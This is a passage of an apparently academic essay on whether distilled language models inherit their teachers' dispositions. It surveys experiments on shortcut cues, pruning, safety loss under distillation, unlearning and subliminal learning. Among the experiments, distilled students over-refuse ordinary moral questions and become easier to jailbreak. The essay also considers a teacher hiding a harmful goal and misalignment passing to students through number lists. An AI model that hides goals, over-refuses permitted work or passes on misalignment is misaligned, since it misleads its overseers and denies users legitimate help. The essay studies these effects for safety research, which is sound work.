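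Wu and colleagues built images with one to three cues to the correct class. The first was a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of animals and vehicles. The second was a picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST with the same class number, so every cat was paired with a dress. The third was a box of random pixels whose position in the photograph depended on the class. These cues can be combined in seven ways. They used one combination for the teacher's data and one for the distillation data, which gave 49 pairings. They tested each student on all seven combinations and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. The teacher and student were both ResNet-18 networks, so the student could have copied the teacher exactly.

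With ordinary distillation on the teacher's probabilities, the student relied on the simplest cue. When the box was present in both the teacher's data and the distillation data, the student learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and largely ignored the photograph and the clothing. The student was faithful to the teacher in this case, because the teacher had also come to rely on the box.

Other pairings produced students that used different cues from their teachers. A student could learn to use the clothing even though its teacher had not, if the clothing and the box appeared together in the distillation images. The teacher presumably classified those images by the box, so its answers also matched the clothing. Such a student can agree with its teacher on every distillation image. But if someone moves the box on a picture of a cat and a dress to the position for trucks, the teacher will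 answer "truck" and the student may still answer "cat".

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of making students more faithful. The first, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty

$$\big\|J_S(x) - J_T(x)\big\|^2$$

where $J_S(x)$ and $J_T(x)$ record how quickly each output of the student and the teacher changes as each pixel changes. Suppose the teacher relies on the box and the student on the dress. Their outputs may be identical, but changing the dress affects only the student's output, so the penalty is large. In the experiments, the effect was small. It mostly made students less likely to learn a cue that was present in the distillation data but absent from the teacher's. Students diverged less from their teachers when both had trained on the same combination of cues, but more when the combinations differed.

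The second method, contrastive training, adjusts the student's internal representations so that a small additional network can detect whether a student representation and a teacher representation came from the same image. Of the three methods, it gave the lowest KL divergence between student and teacher, and students were much less likely to learn the box when only one of the two datasets contained it. But accuracy was around 40% lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer training might recover the lost accuracy, though they didn't test this. They also warn against generalizing from any of these results, because the effects will depend on the type of data.

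These images are artificial, and a language model's training data will rarely contain a cue as convenient as the box. Still, with ordinary distillation, the teacher's probabilities often didn't identify the rule behind its answers, even when the teacher and student had the same design.

### Where pruned networks differ

Pruning, like quantization, can change many of a model's answers while hardly affecting its average score. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several levels of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned networks, which scored 76.68% on ImageNet. For each test picture, they checked whether the most common answer among the 30 networks at a given pruning level differed from the most common answer among the unpruned ones. They also counted the object classes whose accuracy had changed significantly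 more or less than overall accuracy.

| Compressed version | Accuracy | Pictures with a different answer | Classes with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |

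The lowest figures in the table may be mostly due to chance. Rounding weights from 32 bits to 16 barely alters a network's calculations, yet the majority answer changed on 2,019 of the 50,000 pictures. This is probably because Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each method, and two groups can give different majority answers when the vote is close. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a test at the 5% level would also find about 50 significant changes even if nothing had changed. The results for 50% pruning are harder to explain by chance, because performance changed significantly on 170 classes even though accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

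Many of the affected pictures were difficult even for the unpruned network, which was right on only 40% of them. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of the affected pictures required a fine distinction, such as between a cradle and a bassinet, compared with 9% of the others. They also found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected pictures and 9% of the others. So some of the changed answers are no worse than the originals.

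The results on damaged images are more worrying. Removing 90% of the weights reduced accuracy by 5% of its original value on clean images, 8% on images with changed brightness, and 40% on images with shot noise, a kind of graininess. A developer who tested only clean images would greatly underestimate the loss on images with shot noise.

Quantization did less damage than heavy pruning, but removing nine tenths of a network is a much larger change than rounding its weights to eight bits.

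### Distilled reasoning models

Current language models have many behaviours that tests of mathematics and coding don't measure. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) examined several of these behaviours in open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same kind. One group of reasoning models was distilled from a stronger reasoning model, as DeepSeek-R1's smaller versions were.

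The table gives average results for the distilled models and the baselines. Lower is better for toxicity, stereotyping and leaks of personal data.

| Behaviour | Baseline | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Toxicity, instructions forbidding it | 13.46% | 13.77% |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Stereotyping, general jailbreak | 1.82% | 8.75% |
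| Correct moral judgments, neutral instructions | 59.14% | 52.49% |
| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Refusals of questions on events after training | 24.52% | 8.15% |
| Leaks of personal data, direct request | 86.30% | 81.47% |
| Leaks after examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% |
| Leaks after examples of leaking | 96.53% | 49.70% |

Distillation left toxicity almost unchanged and made the models better at protecting personal data. But they stereotyped more than twice as often under neutral instructions, and almost five times as often under the general jailbreak. The distilled models were more cautious than the baselines on some questions and less cautious on others. They refused nearly a third of the moral questions they should have answered, but refused far fewer questions about events they could not have known about. In a separate comparison with adversarial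 requests for harmful content, Kini and colleagues report that the safety score fell from 80% to 20%.

The other kinds of reasoning training often did worse. Under neutral instructions, models trained by reinforcement learning scored 31.37% for toxicity, and models trained on written reasoning scored 41.93%. Kini and colleagues treat training on written reasoning as separate from distillation. But if another model wrote the reasoning, training on it is a form of sequence distillation, so the table may make distillation look better than it is.

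The study also has an important limitation for the argument from matching tests, because it doesn't use the teacher as the baseline. If the teacher stereotypes in 10% of its answers, the student's 10.50% would be a sign of successful copying, but if the teacher's rate is 2%, the student has failed to copy it. Kini and colleagues say that distillation can propagate or amplify a teacher's biases, but their figures can't show which of these happened. The figures do show that a developer can't assume a distilled model will behave like other models of its size.

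Kini and colleagues suggest using KL divergence from the baseline as a warning sign, because the models with the highest divergence often had the worst results. It was unreliable for distillation. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had a divergence of 357 on the neutral toxicity prompts, where distilled models' behaviour hardly changed on average, but only 27 on the neutral moral questions, where refusals rose about sixtyfold. These figures sum differences over whole responses, so a long piece of harmless reasoning can add more to the total than a short refusal.

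### Losing the student's own safety training

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, argue that a student can match its teacher in accuracy, or in how well it predicts text, and still be less truthful or make worse moral judgments. They give as likely reasons that the distillation data may contain few examples of truthfulness or good moral judgment, and that a small student may use its limited capacity for the most common patterns.

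Their experiments were about repairing students, but they also show that a model's score on a capability test may barely change when its preferences do. The researchers adjusted the weights of students distilled from GPT-2, a very old model, to favour better answers on moral and factual questions. Their measure of preference for the better answers improved by 5.3% to 8.6% on the moral questions and by 1.6% to 4.8% on the factual ones. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, got worse by at most 1.6%. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have had trouble telling the repaired student from the original.

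*DART* (2026) reports an attempt to use distillation to teach a model when it is right to treat demographic groups differently. The student learned the teacher's reasoning, but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. *DART* suggests that distillation may be better at passing on knowledge the teacher states than constraints it follows without stating, and presents this as a hypothesis that needs more work. An additional repair stage fixed the problem, leaving the model more accurate and less toxic than it had been before any of this training.

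Distillation can weaken safety training that the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this in several families of models. The students refused harmful requests before distillation, and the distillation data consisted only of harmless tasks. The students became more useful, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. All of these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so the effect may be larger or smaller when developers train the whole model.

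Including refusals in the distillation data doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make students safer by training them on safe responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks worked on the teacher only 3.1% of the time, yet the students became easier to jailbreak. The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's few weaknesses. It also mentions that the students may have forgotten some of their earlier safety training, which seems at least as likely because training on harmless data can have the same effect.

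*ThinkSafe* (2026) reports an exception, in which a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model became 25.3% safer after training on data from Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from a different family. But training on another model's data made reasoning worse in every pairing, while training on safety data that a model had written itself did not. The direction of the change seems to depend on the student, the teacher and the data, so it is hard to predict for a new student without testing.

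### Wider data and on-policy distillation

A defender of the second premise can argue that these students had poor data. If the distillation data had covered more kinds of input, or if the teacher had scored the student's own writing, the differences might have disappeared.

Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view in an experiment with strings of bits. The correct answer depended on whether one part of the string contained an odd or even number of ones, and separate control bits determined which part to count. This rule is hard to learn. They added a much simpler cue, based on a few other bits, that also gave the right answer in some or all of the distillation examples. The teacher had learned only the hard rule, and students learned it too unless the simple cue gave the right answer in every distillation example.

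So a few exceptions to the simple cue can be enough for the student to learn the hard rule. Suppose the cue is right in 99% of examples and no better than chance in the rest. A student that uses only this cue disagrees with its teacher on 0.5% of examples, and these keep adding to the loss until the student learns the hard rule. Wu and colleagues found that learning took longer as exceptions became rarer, so in practice training might end before the student learns the rule. Adding Jacobian matching made learning faster.

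This helps a developer who knows which shortcut to worry about, or whose data happen to include exceptions to it. Broad data will contain exceptions to many shortcuts that nobody has thought of. But an exception to one shortcut may be consistent with another, and even a very large dataset may lack some of the conditions that matter most, such as signs that nobody is monitoring the model.

Evidence on whether larger datasets help is mixed. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of an image classifier pretrained on 300 million images. The copies disagreed on 25.3% of the ObjectNet photographs, about half the rate for ResNet-50. This was still 2.7 times their rate on ImageNet pictures from the same categories, even though they all started from the same pretrained weights, which favored agreement. Better data also can't help much if the student fails to match the teacher on the data it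 already has, as happened in Stanton and colleagues' experiments.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them, but the developer still chooses the prompts. If the prompts are all about mathematics, the teacher will probably never score the student's answer to a request for help making a weapon.

On-policy training also does not guarantee a close match on the prompts that the developer does use. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was steered so strongly towards refusal that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its student, trained on-policy, did not refuse harmless instructions in this way. SafeSteer aims to transfer only the useful part of the teacher's caution, so this result was intended and is not evidence that on-policy students usually differ this much from their teachers. A developer who knows only that a student was trained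 on-policy still needs to know which prompts it answered and which parts of its answers the teacher corrected.

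## Models that agree in outputs and differ inside

A student whose outputs stayed close to its teacher's on every kind of prompt, including rare ones, might still produce them by a different internal process. The two models would then not share a disposition on the causal reading, which requires similar internal properties to produce the behaviour. If the outputs match exactly, a theorem supports surprisingly strong conclusions about one layer of the network. But a developer distilling a language model can expect a very close match at most, and the theorem does not apply to those.

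### Identical outputs

By the last step of its computation, a language model has turned the text $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, $f(x)$, which is its final representation of that text. It also stores a list of $m$ numbers, $g(y)$, for each token $y$. To get the logit of $y$, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so that

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

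Different representations can give the same probabilities. For example, doubling the first number in every $f(x)$ and halving the first number in every $g(y)$ leaves all the logits unchanged. The same is true of any invertible linear map of the representations, such as a rotation, if the token vectors $g(y)$ change to compensate.

Under certain conditions, the representations can't differ in any other way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates this theorem from earlier work on identifiability, which concerns whether the available observations fit only one hypothesis about a system. If two models have the same $m$ and the same vocabulary, and give every token the same probability after every text, then there is a single invertible matrix $A$ such that $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for every $x$.

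The proof is short. Pick a token $y_0$ and compare every other token with it, which cancels the denominator:

$$f(x)^\top\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both models, so the left-hand side is too. Now choose $m$ tokens and make the differences $g(y) - g(y_0)$ the columns of a matrix $L$, with $L'$ for the other model. This gives $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

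$$f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top f'(x)$$

The matrix in front of $f'(x)$ doesn't depend on the text. $L$ is invertible only if the first model's token vectors point in enough different directions to span all $m$ dimensions, and $A$ is invertible only if that model's representations of texts do the same. Language models meet this "diversity condition" easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, many more than its representations have dimensions.

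The theorem narrows the earlier possibility that two models with identical outputs might differ in whether they represent a false sentence as false. If a linear rule (a weighted sum) can compute whether a sentence is true from one model's final representation, then some linear rule must also work on the other model's.

However, the theorem doesn't constrain how a model computes $f(x)$. A lookup table that stored the teacher's final representation of every text would satisfy the theorem without having the teacher's causal basis. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the result to earlier layers as an open problem. The theorem also requires the student and teacher to have the same $m$, but a smaller student will often have shorter representations than its teacher.

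### Nearly identical outputs

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' outputs can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when the models' representations are far from being linear maps of each other.

In a two-dimensional example of their construction, six vectors of length $\rho$ are spaced evenly around a circle, one for each of the labels "cat", "dog", "truck", "ship", "plane" and "bird", in that order. The first model represents each picture by a vector of length 1 in the direction of the correct label. For a picture of a cat, its joint second choices are therefore "dog" and "bird", the labels on either side of "cat". The second model swaps the positions of "dog" and "truck", along with its representations of dogs and trucks. It gives "cat" exactly the same probability as the first model does, but its joint second choices are "truck" and "bird".

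With $\rho = 10$, each second choice has a probability of about 0.7%, and the KL divergence on the cat picture is 0.066. The divergence falls to 0.0009 with $\rho = 20$ and to 0.000009 with $\rho = 30$, while the representations of the pictures do not change. No linear map turns the first arrangement into the second. In the first model, "plane" is directly opposite "dog", so a linear map that moved dogs would have to move planes too.

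Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models built on this principle. As they increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of representations are linear maps of each other, never rose above 0.001.

They designed these pairs to make the point, and their evidence from ordinary training is weaker. When they trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, with two-dimensional representations, trucks fell between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in the other. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a canonical correlation of 0.55. But the KL divergence between them was not small, at about 1.1, and two dimensions are very few for ten classes. On synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large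 models may be more alike inside than the theorem requires.

### A rare response

The construction works because of the same insensitivity to rare behaviour that weakens the distillation loss. Suppose that, for some prompt, the teacher gives a harmful response with probability $10^{-6}$ and the student gives it with probability $10^{-12}$. The contribution to the divergence is

$$10^{-6} \times \ln\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-12}} \approx 10^{-6} \times 13.8 \approx 0.00001$$

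An average over many prompts would not reveal this difference, and testers who sampled a million responses to this prompt from each model might well miss it too. But the log-odds of the response, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are about $-13.8$ in the teacher and $-27.6$ in the student, a difference of nearly 14.

That difference could matter if something shifts the odds. Suppose a jailbreak or a little further training adds 14 to the log-odds of the harmful response in both models. The teacher would then give that response 55% of the time, and the student about once in 830,000 attempts. A real intervention might not shift both models equally, but the example shows that when two models both have a practically zero probability of a harmful response, one may need a much larger shift than the other before that response becomes likely.

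### Measuring distance in logits

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose a measure that does register such differences. Let $u(x)$ be a model's logits for the text $x$, shifted so that they average zero. The squared logit distance between two models is

$$d^2 = E_x\,\big\|u(x) - u'(x)\big\|^2$$

If the harmful response and one harmless alternative were the only options in the example, $d^2$ for that prompt would be about 95.

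Closeness on this measure does guarantee similar final representations. With $m_{CCA}$ for the mean canonical correlation, Nielsen and colleagues prove that

$$m_{CCA} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

where $\mu_m$ measures how much the teacher's logits vary in the direction in which they vary least, out of the $m$ available. If $m = 10$, $\mu_m = 2$ and $d^2 = 1$, the correlation is at least 0.95. If $\mu_m$ is only 0.01, the formula gives $-9$, which guarantees nothing. A related bound covers concepts. If a linear rule can read a concept off the teacher's representation, then some linear rule can read it off the student's with an error that is at most proportional to $d^2$.

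They also worked out what a KL divergence reveals about the logit distance. If neither model ever gives any token a probability below $\tau$, then

$$2\,D_{KL} \;\le\; d^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{KL}$$

The upper limit is finite but usually too high to be useful. In the example, where $\tau$ is $10^{-12}$, the limit is about 40 billion, while the true value is 95. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 0.00001. Even at that maximum, the divergence would have to be below 0.00000002 to guarantee that $d^2$ is under 1.

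To test whether this matters in distillation, Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on artificial pictures of birds from 33 classes. Each picture also had one of 33 attributes, such as a crest of a certain colour, which the teachers learned to encode in their final representation. The researchers then distilled students with the same architecture, using either KL divergence or differences in logits, and tested whether a linear rule could still recover the attribute.

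| Model | Correct class | Attribute recovered | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would recover the attribute about 3% of the time, so the KL students had lost nearly all of it, even though they classified birds slightly better than their teachers. A developer's tool for reading a worrying concept from the teacher's representation might fail on a student with equally good test results, and the developer might find that no linear replacement works.

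The contrast may make KL divergence look like a worse measure than it is. On the birds, the logit students were closer to their teachers even in KL divergence than the students trained to minimize it. The two groups therefore didn't match their teachers equally well, and part of the contrast comes from how well training worked. Nielsen and colleagues also tested only image classifiers and synthetic data, and they suggest language models as the next step. Matching logits has a drawback too, because the student copies the teacher's very low logits even when they are noise, as Hinton and colleagues had already warned.

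### Inside GPT-2 and its student

Two models could reach the same final representation by quite different steps. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared these steps in GPT2-small, an old language model with 12 layers, and DistilGPT2, a distilled version with 6 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token.

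The task was to continue a sequence of numbers. Haskins and Adams disabled parts of each model to find out which ones mattered, replacing their activations with averages taken from corrupted prompts. They measured how much this shrank the gap between the logit of the correct next number and the logit of the last number in the sequence. The table gives the percentage decrease after they disabled the most influential head of each kind.

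| What the head does | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | 28% | no such head |
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Picks out the number to continue from | 35% | 78% |

The student shared much of its teacher's method, keeping three of the four kinds of head. It lost the head that detects repeated items and relied far more on each of the others. The teacher computed the next number in MLPs 9 and 10, and the student seems to have merged these into its MLP 4, whose activations had cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 with theirs (1 would mean the same direction). The student had no counterpart to the teacher's MLP 8. That block pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number, so losing it was, if anything, an improvement.

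Haskins and Adams conclude that the student is less robust because it has no backup when an attention head fails. They measured this only by disabling components. They also expect the student to perform worse on unfamiliar inputs, which is plausible and agrees with earlier work they cite, but their main experiments don't test it. Attention heads don't normally fail in use, but pruning or further training might weaken one, and the same damage would hurt the student more than the teacher.

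These two models were also not closely matched in their outputs. The correct number's logit exceeded the wrong one's by about 10 in the teacher but by less than 4 in the student. The student also had half as many layers, which forced it to reorganize the computation, so a student the same size as the teacher might have changed less. Still, DistilBERT, the distilled version of BERT, showed the same general pattern. It merged some of its teacher's parts, omitted others and relied more heavily on fewer parts.

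Haskins and Adams also propose a score for internal similarity. They pair each component of the teacher with the most similar one in the student, then average

$$S_i\,\big(1 - |I_S^i - I_T^i|\big)$$

over the pairs, where $S_i$ is the similarity of the activations and $I_S^i$ and $I_T^i$ are the importance of the component to each model. The GPT-2 pair scored 0.94 on number sequences, where the models' logit gaps differed by 6.2, and 0.90 on word sequences, where they differed by only 2.0. Closer performance therefore didn't mean closer internals. But the highest score of all was on trivia questions that both models got wrong, so a high score is no proof that they share a working skill.

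### Relearning a suppressed skill

The most direct evidence that internal differences can matter comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), a study of unlearning, which means removing an unwanted skill from a trained model. Existing methods suppress the skill, but a small amount of further training on the unwanted material usually brings it back.

Lee and colleagues first asked whether this would happen even if the suppression were perfect. They trained one small language model, the reference model, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another with the same architecture, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they distilled the oracle into two students, using both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence was close to zero. One student started from the weights of the reference model, which had already learned Korean, and the other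 from random weights. On the distillation text, both students behaved almost exactly like a model that had never seen Korean.

The researchers then trained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The student that had started from the reference model relearned Korean quickly, while the student with the random start learned it slowly, at about the same pace as the oracle. A second experiment gave the same result with arithmetic, where the models kept addition and subtraction and lost multiplication and division. The gap between the learning curves is large, though Lee and colleagues don't report a single ratio of speeds.

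A developer who wants to remove a skill usually won't have an oracle, because training one means finding and deleting all the relevant material from the original data. So Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary suppressed model as the teacher. One suppression method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given the unwanted material, while keeping its performance on everything else. In arithmetic, this cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 80%. They then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized network with the same architecture.

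The student behaved like the suppressed model, but it relearned the missing skill far more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never trained on the unwanted material. Distillation slowed relearning less when the suppression had gone badly. In arithmetic, one suppression method left 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden operations and only 62% on the permitted ones, and the student distilled from that model was less resistant to relearning than the other students.

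In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee attributes the difference to what remains in the weights. Most suppression methods change a model's outputs without changing its weights much, so the structure behind the skill survives and further training only has to reconnect it. A student with random starting weights never builds that structure, because matching its teacher's outputs doesn't require it.

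A further experiment supports this explanation. Instead of starting the student from scratch, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model's weights $\theta$ to varying degrees and then repaired the result by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets the extent of the damage. With a larger $\alpha$, the repaired model relearned the skill more slowly and the repair took more computation. Stanton and colleagues had used almost the same mixture for the opposite purpose, to start their student close to the teacher's weights, because this helped it copy the teacher. In the repaired model, starting close to the old weights also preserved a skill that no longer showed in the outputs.

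In its strongest form, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation. In the LessWrong discussion *distillation robustifies unlearning*, one critic pointed out that even half of that robustness took around 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off.

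### Whether the two models differ in disposition

On the behavioural reading, the suppressed model and its student share the disposition not to multiply if they agree on every prompt, not just those in the tests. On the intervention reading they don't share it, because the same training makes the suppressed model multiply much sooner than the student. They don't share it on the causal reading either, because the suppressed model contains the machinery for multiplication and something that blocks it, while the student never had the machinery. This case is about as close as experiments have come to the imaginary teacher that contained instructions for a bomb but never gave them.

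Someone who prefers the behavioural reading could try to explain this result by counting training as one more condition. Iron is disposed to rust even though rusting changes it, so perhaps the suppressed model is disposed to multiply after a hundred steps of training. But training produces new weights, and if a model's parameters are part of what identifies it, as Harding and Sharadin suggest, then the model that multiplies afterwards is a different one. Rusting doesn't replace the iron with another object in quite the same way, although the distinction isn't sharp.

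Relearning speed also has to be judged by comparison, because almost any model can acquire a skill with enough training. One of the researchers said in the LessWrong discussion that even the arithmetic oracle reached 50% accuracy under the strongest attack on operations that were missing from its original training. An attacker's eventual success therefore doesn't show that a skill was hidden in the weights, but unusually fast success, compared with a model that never had the skill, is much better evidence.

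The first experiment also has a gap. Lee's essay treats both students as behaviourally equivalent to the oracle, but a KL divergence near zero doesn't establish equivalence. The student that initially knew Korean might still give the right Korean continuation a probability of $10^{-6}$ where the oracle gives it $10^{-12}$. If so, part of the difference in relearning speed was already present in the outputs, and examining the logits might have revealed it. The one-weight and two-weight models discussed earlier prove that models can respond differently to training even when their outputs are the same. We don't know how much of the effect in Lee and colleagues' experiment was undetectable from the outputs.

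### From skills to goals

Lee's essay suggests that if the same method were applied to a model that behaves well while secretly pursuing some other aim, a fresh student might learn only the good behavior. Lee reasons that the student builds its structure from the teacher's outputs alone, so if those outputs are all safe, it may not learn the teacher's hidden harmful abilities. Lee calls this account speculative.

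The researchers were more guarded in discussion. One of them wrote that the results "weakly suggest" that good behaviour, such as resistance to jailbreaks, would pass to the student. The same researcher wasn't sure that distillation would reliably transfer scheming or a misaligned goal, since it is unclear how these develop, and added that later training could make the student misaligned anyway. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* calls such techniques mildly to moderately promising and their effectiveness hard to reason about.

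A goal differs from a skill in ways that justify this caution. Lee and colleagues could define the unwanted skill with a collection of Korean text and check that the suppressed model did badly on it, but nobody has a collection of all the situations that a hidden goal would affect. A goal might also slightly change the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts, and the student trains on those probabilities.

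Even a plain fact can leak in this way. In one example from the discussion, a company has data centres in two places, one of them secret. A developer removes from the distillation data every sentence that mentions the secret location, but keeps a sentence about the other one. When the teacher reaches the place name in that sentence, it gives both locations a high probability, so the student learns about both. In a preliminary experiment with simple stories, students did well on material that the researchers had removed from the distillation data. Removing the unwanted material did work when it was in Korean and the rest was in English. A goal that influences many kinds of decision is probably more like the simple stories than the Korean text.

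The same results count against assuming that good dispositions carry over. If a fresh student acquires only what its teacher's outputs require, it may not acquire whatever makes the teacher cautious. It may instead learn a narrower rule that produces the same refusals on the distillation data. A developer who relies on distillation to remove a teacher's bad dispositions can't also assume that it will preserve all the good ones.

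### If the behaviour never differs

If two models always produce the same outputs and their weights stay fixed, it makes no practical difference which heads or blocks produced those outputs, because people are harmed by what a model outputs. Some internal differences are even welcome, such as the loss of the block that made GPT-2 repeat itself, or the absence of a dangerous skill that the teacher has but suppresses.

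But finite testing can't establish that the two models never behave differently. Developers have to predict behaviour on untested prompts, and a shared mechanism gives them a reason to expect the models' outputs to keep matching.

The theorem about identical outputs strengthens this reply. It applies to two models whose final representations have the same size, if at least one of the models meets the diversity condition. It implies that if no linear map connects these representations, the models give some token different probabilities after some text. Those probabilities may be as close as $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$, and the difference may never matter. The theorem does not guarantee a difference in outputs when earlier layers differ, so two models could in principle differ there and still always give the same outputs.

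Models with the same outputs can still behave differently as soon as someone trains them further. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, two models that had both matched the same oracle diverged within 500 steps of further training.

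## Which teacher dispositions pass to the student

Most of the experiments so far found that models differed in ways tests had missed. Tests can also miss similarities, because a student sometimes acquires a disposition from its teacher that nobody tested for and that never comes up in its training data. A developer may therefore have reasons, unrelated to matching test results, to expect a student to share its teacher's dispositions. The strength of those reasons depends on which dispositions pass to the student and under what conditions.

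### Preferences passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the best-known effect of this kind, which they named subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2026. They gave a language model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce text with no visible connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A student trained on this text often acquired the trait.

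*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the procedure. The experimenters use the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell the teacher that it loves owls. They show it the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and ask for up to ten more, and it continues with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and trains on these answers, without the instruction about owls. Then the experimenters ask the student in many different ways what its favourite animal is.

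Training on numbers of any kind might change the student's answers, so the experiment needs a control. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained control students on numbers the same model generated without the added preference. Long training damaged the controls' general language ability about as much as the other students', but the controls didn't acquire the preference.

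The effect can be very large or absent, depending on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained two students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. One, trained only through a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which lets each weight matrix change in just one direction, named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. The other, which had all of its weights trained, did so 3% of the time. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model without this training named the cat 2% of the time, so the preference probably did not pass to the second student.

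Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded from similar results that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. They found that it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. Feng and colleagues dispute that conclusion. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank increased. They could also strengthen transfer without changing the rank, by penalizing large weights in the adapter or by adding more distinct examples. Transfer required orders of magnitude more data when they trained all the weights than when they trained a rank-2 adapter. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer in a small model after training all its weights. So the effect isn't specific to LoRA, and a student that acquires nothing from 25,800 examples might still acquire something from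 a much larger dataset.

A developer can also easily miss the trait by testing with the wrong system prompt or questions. Nief and colleagues trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At one adapter rank, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same system prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default one. The rate before training was 8.9%. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

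The method that passed on a love of owls can also pass on harmful traits. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that Cloud and colleagues' student models became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the student and teacher start from the same weights, and the teacher then takes a small training step. If the student takes a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights usually move closer to the teacher's and never move further away.

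The proof below follows the derivation by Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, in a simpler form. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's weights after its step. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how quickly each output on the chosen input changes with each weight. For a small $\delta$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

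$$\Delta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\delta$$

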